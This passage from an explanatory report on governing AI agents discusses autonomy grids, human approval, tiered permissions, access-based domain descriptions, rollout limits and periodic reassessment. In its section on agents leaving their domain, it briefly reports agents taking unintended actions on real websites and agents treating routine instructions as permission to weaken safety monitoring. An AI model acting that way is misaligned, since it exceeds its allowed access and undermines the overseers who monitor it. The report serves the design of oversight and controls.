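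In the virus laboratory, people should approve each design before anyone builds it. The charity's AI should write drafts for staff to choose from and send.

Human approval is the standard remedy in all of these schemes, but it works better in some parts of the grid than in others. Someone approving a chip order can rely on programs that have checked the function, timing and layout, but someone approving a virus has no such programs and may not recognise what an unfamiliar gene will do. If the AI is strongly uncontainable, even a careful reading of its plan may not help. Approval is therefore least reliable in the domains where the ranking gives the most reason to require it. People in those domains need limits that hold even when the reviewer is wrong, such as sealed rooms for the viruses and small trial mailings for the charity.

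This is also the main thing the ranking adds to an assessment of stakes. The chip order and the virus are in the same column, so a company that looked only at stakes would probably give both the same protection.

The two axes aren't fully independent. To put a task in the left-hand column, somebody has to know an upper limit on the harm, which is hard when the options are unknown. If the charity refused gifts above £20, that would cap what each donor loses directly, but not the effect of a frightening message on a lonely reader. The bottom-left cell is therefore empty, although a task could move there if someone found a limit that covered every serious kind of harm.

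### The most useful agents work in the least understood domains

In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) suggest criteria for deciding whether a job needs an agent. The steps should be hard to define in advance, the information messy and the work spread over several systems. In their two hypothetical examples, coordinating patients' discharge from hospital meets the criteria, but reviewing code against fixed style rules doesn't, because a simpler program would do.

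Agents are most useful in jobs whose steps nobody can list, but the grid allows them the least autonomy in those jobs. A company that followed the grid mechanically would give its agents freedom mainly in jobs that ordinary software could have done.

Arora and colleagues offer a way to keep much of the benefit by dividing the actions within one job into three tiers. The hospital agent may read charts and compare lists of medicines by itself, may draft discharge instructions that a clinician must approve, and may never sign a discharge order. The job as a whole is open-ended, but the hospital can understand and limit most of the individual actions. The same approach would let a charity's AI research donors' interests unsupervised while staff kept control of what it sent.

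### Agents and results that leave their domain

Every score is valid only if the agent stays in the scored domain. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. On 20 October, OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

An agent's score should cover everything its tools let it reach, even if its assignment is narrow. A theorem prover with a web browser therefore needs a score for the web. Such combinations are becoming more common. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied 177,436 public tools that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that let an agent change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads.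 General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or a whole computer, rose from 41% to 50%.

Downloads don't show how often agents use a tool, and the data leaves out companies' private tools. Still, the trend toward general-purpose tools complicates any ranking by domain. Stein points out that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has a clear set of risks, but a browser can fetch a needed file or a piece of malware. If most agents end up with general-purpose tools, most of them will belong in the bottom row of the grid, whatever domain they work in.

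An agent confined to one domain can still produce results that are used outside it. A protein design does nothing as a file, but somebody may order the DNA. ExxonMobil's engineering assistant only gives advice, but engineers install equipment based on it. If they accepted every recommendation without thinking, a system classified as A2 would be close to A4 in practice.

Supervisors could test whether reviewers are paying attention by slipping known bad recommendations into an agent's output and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures they see.

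An AI's results are harder to track when they pass to other organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: agents under one organisation, agents from several organisations under shared rules, and agents on the open internet. In each successive setting, other parties hold more of the useful controls. For example, a company can delete a bad file from its own system but can't remove it from a stranger's agent. A score should therefore cover the path from the AI's output to the next reliable check, even if that path crosses into another domain.

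### Developers who describe their own domains

A developer usually writes the first description of its system's domain, and it benefits from describing that domain narrowly. The maker of a sales agent might call it "a tool for drafting product descriptions", which sounds far safer than a system that negotiates with customers. The EU's classes depend on the intended purpose the maker states, autonomy certificates would start from the developer's own case, and a driving permit starts from the operational design domain the company defines. When marketing a product, a company has a reason to emphasize its autonomy instead, as Cadence did when it announced "Level-5 autonomy" for its chip-design agent. A company may therefore describe the same product as highly independent to buyers and tightly limited to regulators.

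The best defence is to describe the domain by what the agent can access instead of by its purpose. An assessor can list the accounts, tools, data and machines the agent can reach, and can test whether the list is complete. The intentions of the agent's maker are much harder to check. California's rules have a similar safeguard. A company must certify that its cars cannot leave the stated domain, and the DMV can restrict the permit if the description turns out to be wrong.

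### Limits that make a mistaken score less costly

Scores will sometimes be wrong, so a company needs protections that don't depend on them.

Limiting an agent's access is the most direct way to restrict its autonomy. Cuneo and colleagues recommend that, where feasible, software outside the AI should enforce important prohibitions without relying on the AI's interpretation of them. In their example of an imaginary bank, a client approves a payment to a named person for an exact amount. The payment service checks those details again before any money moves, and the agent has no password that would let it skip the check. An instruction not to make other payments would be weaker, because the agent might misread it. Replacing the agent's browser with a few narrow tools has a similar effect, though the agent will then be unable to do some jobs.

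Reversible steps help if people notice the problem in time. The number of people whom a bad change reaches is roughly

people reached per day × (days to notice + days to withdraw)

If an agent writes to 1,000 people a day, and staff need three days to notice a problem and one more to stop it, about 4,000 people will get the messages. Starting with 50 people a day cuts that to 200. The smaller start doesn't help those 200, and some harms, such as a delusion or a leaked secret, last after staff stop the agent. Reversibility also depends on where the agent works. Zheng and colleagues note that programmers can undo an AI's change to stored code, but nobody can undo a command once a chemical plant has carried it out.

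Loss limits, like the position caps that brokers use, need to cover all of a company's agents together. Fifty trading agents that each stay within a $2 million cap can hold positions worth $100 million, and if they run on the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once. Other domains could limit quantities instead of money, such as how many new organisms a laboratory may keep or how many times an AI may contact one person.

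Finally, scores need regular renewal. Cuneo and colleagues would reassess an agent after a change in its model, data, tools, scale or authority, and would not carry its permission over to another job. After every model upgrade, Arora and colleagues would repeat the tests at the boundaries between tiers as well as check the new model's accuracy. A period without reported failures counts in an agent's favour only if the company's monitoring would have caught a failure.

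The renewal also has to be based on a long enough record. The closed-lane incidents in Waymo's November recall began more than three months after its cars started to return to the freeways, so anyone reviewing the June update in the first few weeks could easily have concluded that it had worked.
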